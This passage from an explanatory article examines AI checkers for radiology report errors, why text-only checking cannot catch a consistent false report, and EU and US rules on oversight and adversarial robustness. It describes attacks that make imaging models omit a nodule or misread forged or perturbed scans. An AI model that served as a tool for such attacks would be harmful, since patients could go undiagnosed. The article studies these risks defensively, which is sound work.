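| Physically impossible finding | 34–48% | 25–40% |
| Contradiction affecting the diagnosis | 71–89% | 55–79% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 72–85% | 62–73% |

The models often missed statements that a radiologist would immediately recognise as impossible, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. They did better on advice that didn't fit the findings, such as recommending an urgent CT for a patient with a normal X-ray.

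Both models detected more than half of the serious errors, but they detected the error and named the right category in only 48.2% and 36.0% of cases. The paper's statement that the models failed to detect most of the serious errors therefore doesn't quite match its figures. Every test report contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every report would have scored 100% for detection. Both models were fairly old by June 2026, and the researchers used simple prompts without examples, so newer or better-prompted models may do better.

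Two later studies used real reporting errors and had better results. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 detected 89% of 1,431 errors from a hospital in Wenzhou. On a smaller set, it detected 83% with a 3% false-positive rate, about the same detection rate as junior radiologists (80%) and senior radiologists (78%). DeepSeek-R1 took 17.1 hours to check 1,263 reports, or about 49 seconds each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 85% and took about eight seconds per report.

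DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to look for errors while they prepared the answer key. A senior radiologist reviewed its suggestions, but an error that only DeepSeek-R1 flagged could have entered the key and then counted in the model's favor.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested the model Qwen3 on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming. Senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. In a separate set of 300 faulty reports, Qwen3 correctly classified 96% of the errors and took 5.8 seconds per report, while three radiologists correctly classified 45% to 67% and took about a minute per report.

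When errors are rare, most of a checker's alarms can be false, as with detectors for injected text and forged scans. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a checker on 1,000 ordinary reports without planting any errors. It flagged 192 reports, but only 12 of them contained a real error. When a second model prepared the text and the checker then rechecked its initial findings, the system flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them contained real errors. At an assumed fee of $3 for each human review, the total cost fell from $586 to $270 per 1,000 reports. Nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

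### Why reading the text isn't enough

None of these checkers saw the scan. Zhou, Wei and colleagues excluded reports whose errors could be verified only on the image, along with diagnoses that doctors had revised because of a misdiagnosis. In the Kunming study, the radiologists who prepared the answer key also saw only text. A high score in these tests means the model is good at finding errors visible in the report, such as a contradiction between two sentences.

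A false report can be perfectly consistent. Suppose two patients have the same draft: "The lungs are clear. The heart is normal in size." One patient is healthy, and the other has a nodule that an attack made the drafting model omit. A checker that receives only these sentences has the same input for both patients. If it flags this text with probability q, then:

P(flag | nodule omitted) = P(flag | lungs really clear) = q

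A checker with q = 0.9 would catch 90% of the omitted nodules, but it would also flag 90% of the healthy patients. A more intelligent model would have the same trade-off, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell a patient with an omitted nodule from a healthy one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose testing models that also receive the image and clinical context.

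More text can help if it differs between the patients. An earlier report might mention a nodule, or the doctor's order might mention a lump found on another scan. The checker could then flag that the new draft leaves it out. But this wouldn't work for a patient with no earlier scans, or for a tumour that has appeared since the last one.

A checking model that reads the image could catch the omission if the same attack doesn't fool it. It would need a different image encoder from the drafting model's and its own copy of the scan from the hospital archive, which could expose a change made on the way to the vendor. But if the attacker had altered the archived file, both models would receive the altered image, and a forged tumour would probably mislead both.

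### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act addresses the two terms of the formula in separate articles. Article 15 covers the model's errors, including those caused by attacks, and Article 14 covers the people who oversee it. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires companies to supply a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't require companies to measure what share of a system's errors clinicians approve, or set a maximum for that share.

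Knowing that the software can be wrong may not be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. Bernstein's radiologists were told only that the software's AUC was above 0.85, so they knew it could make mistakes, but its wrong labels still misled them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that supply AI and doing too little to address design and context as causes of automation bias. Hospitals control much of that context, including the number of scans per shift.

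Article 14's two-person rule applies only to certain biometric identification systems, not to cancer diagnosis. It requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as border control.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model err, as a type of attack. High-risk systems must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control such attacks "where appropriate". Pixel perturbations clearly fit this description, and text placed in an image to mislead the model probably does too. A forged tumour fits less well, because the model may correctly describe the altered scan. The Act also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about whether this covers an employee who has permission to edit the files.

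Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't explicitly require a figure for accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help develop technical standards and benchmarks that would make them more precise.

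These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Scan-reading devices fall under the later date. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked the change so it would take effect before the 2026 date.

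The duties could still become narrower for medical software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act where another EU law already contains equivalent AI requirements. The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience. This change probably wouldn't exempt drafting software that a company describes as a way to save time, because the Act also covers AI that is itself a certified medical device.

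### What US device law requires

US law has no single equivalent of the AI Act, so the requirements depend on the type of device. The federal rule for image management software, 21 CFR 892.2050, places it in Class II, the middle risk class, and refers to technical standards such as DICOM. Following these standards helps a scan display properly but doesn't make a diagnosis reliable under attack.

The rule for software that marks suspicious areas, 21 CFR 892.2070, comes closer to the second term. Manufacturers must show in tests that the device improves readers' performance, and must describe situations in which it may fail. Readers can improve on average while doing worse whenever the software is wrong, so a product could meet the testing requirement and still have the problem Taib and colleagues found.

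Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components. These requirements have applied to new submissions since March 2023.

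Section 524B doesn't mention adversarial images. A company could patch every known flaw in its servers and still sell a model that misreads a scan after a tiny pixel change. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes altered inputs among the threats to consider, but guidance isn't binding the way a statute is.

### Whom jurors blame

A radiologist deciding whether to overrule the software may also think about a possible lawsuit. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public would judge such lawsuits. Participants acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The AI had also missed it in some versions and had found it in others.

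Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. For the brain bleed, about 73% did so, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce the blame. Participants read short written cases, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

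The result gives radiologists a reason to follow up an invented finding even if they doubt it, as two radiologists in the brain aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to do. They have less incentive to follow up when software wrongly reports a normal scan, because jurors are more forgiving of a radiologist who made the same mistake as the software. This would benefit an attacker who hides a disease.

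If a patient sued after an attack, the court would also have to consider whether the developer or the hospital could have prevented the attack. To show that someone had altered the image, the hospital would need the original scan, the copy the model received and the draft the model produced. A hospital that had deleted the draft to make its radiologists more independent might not be able to prove that the attack happened.
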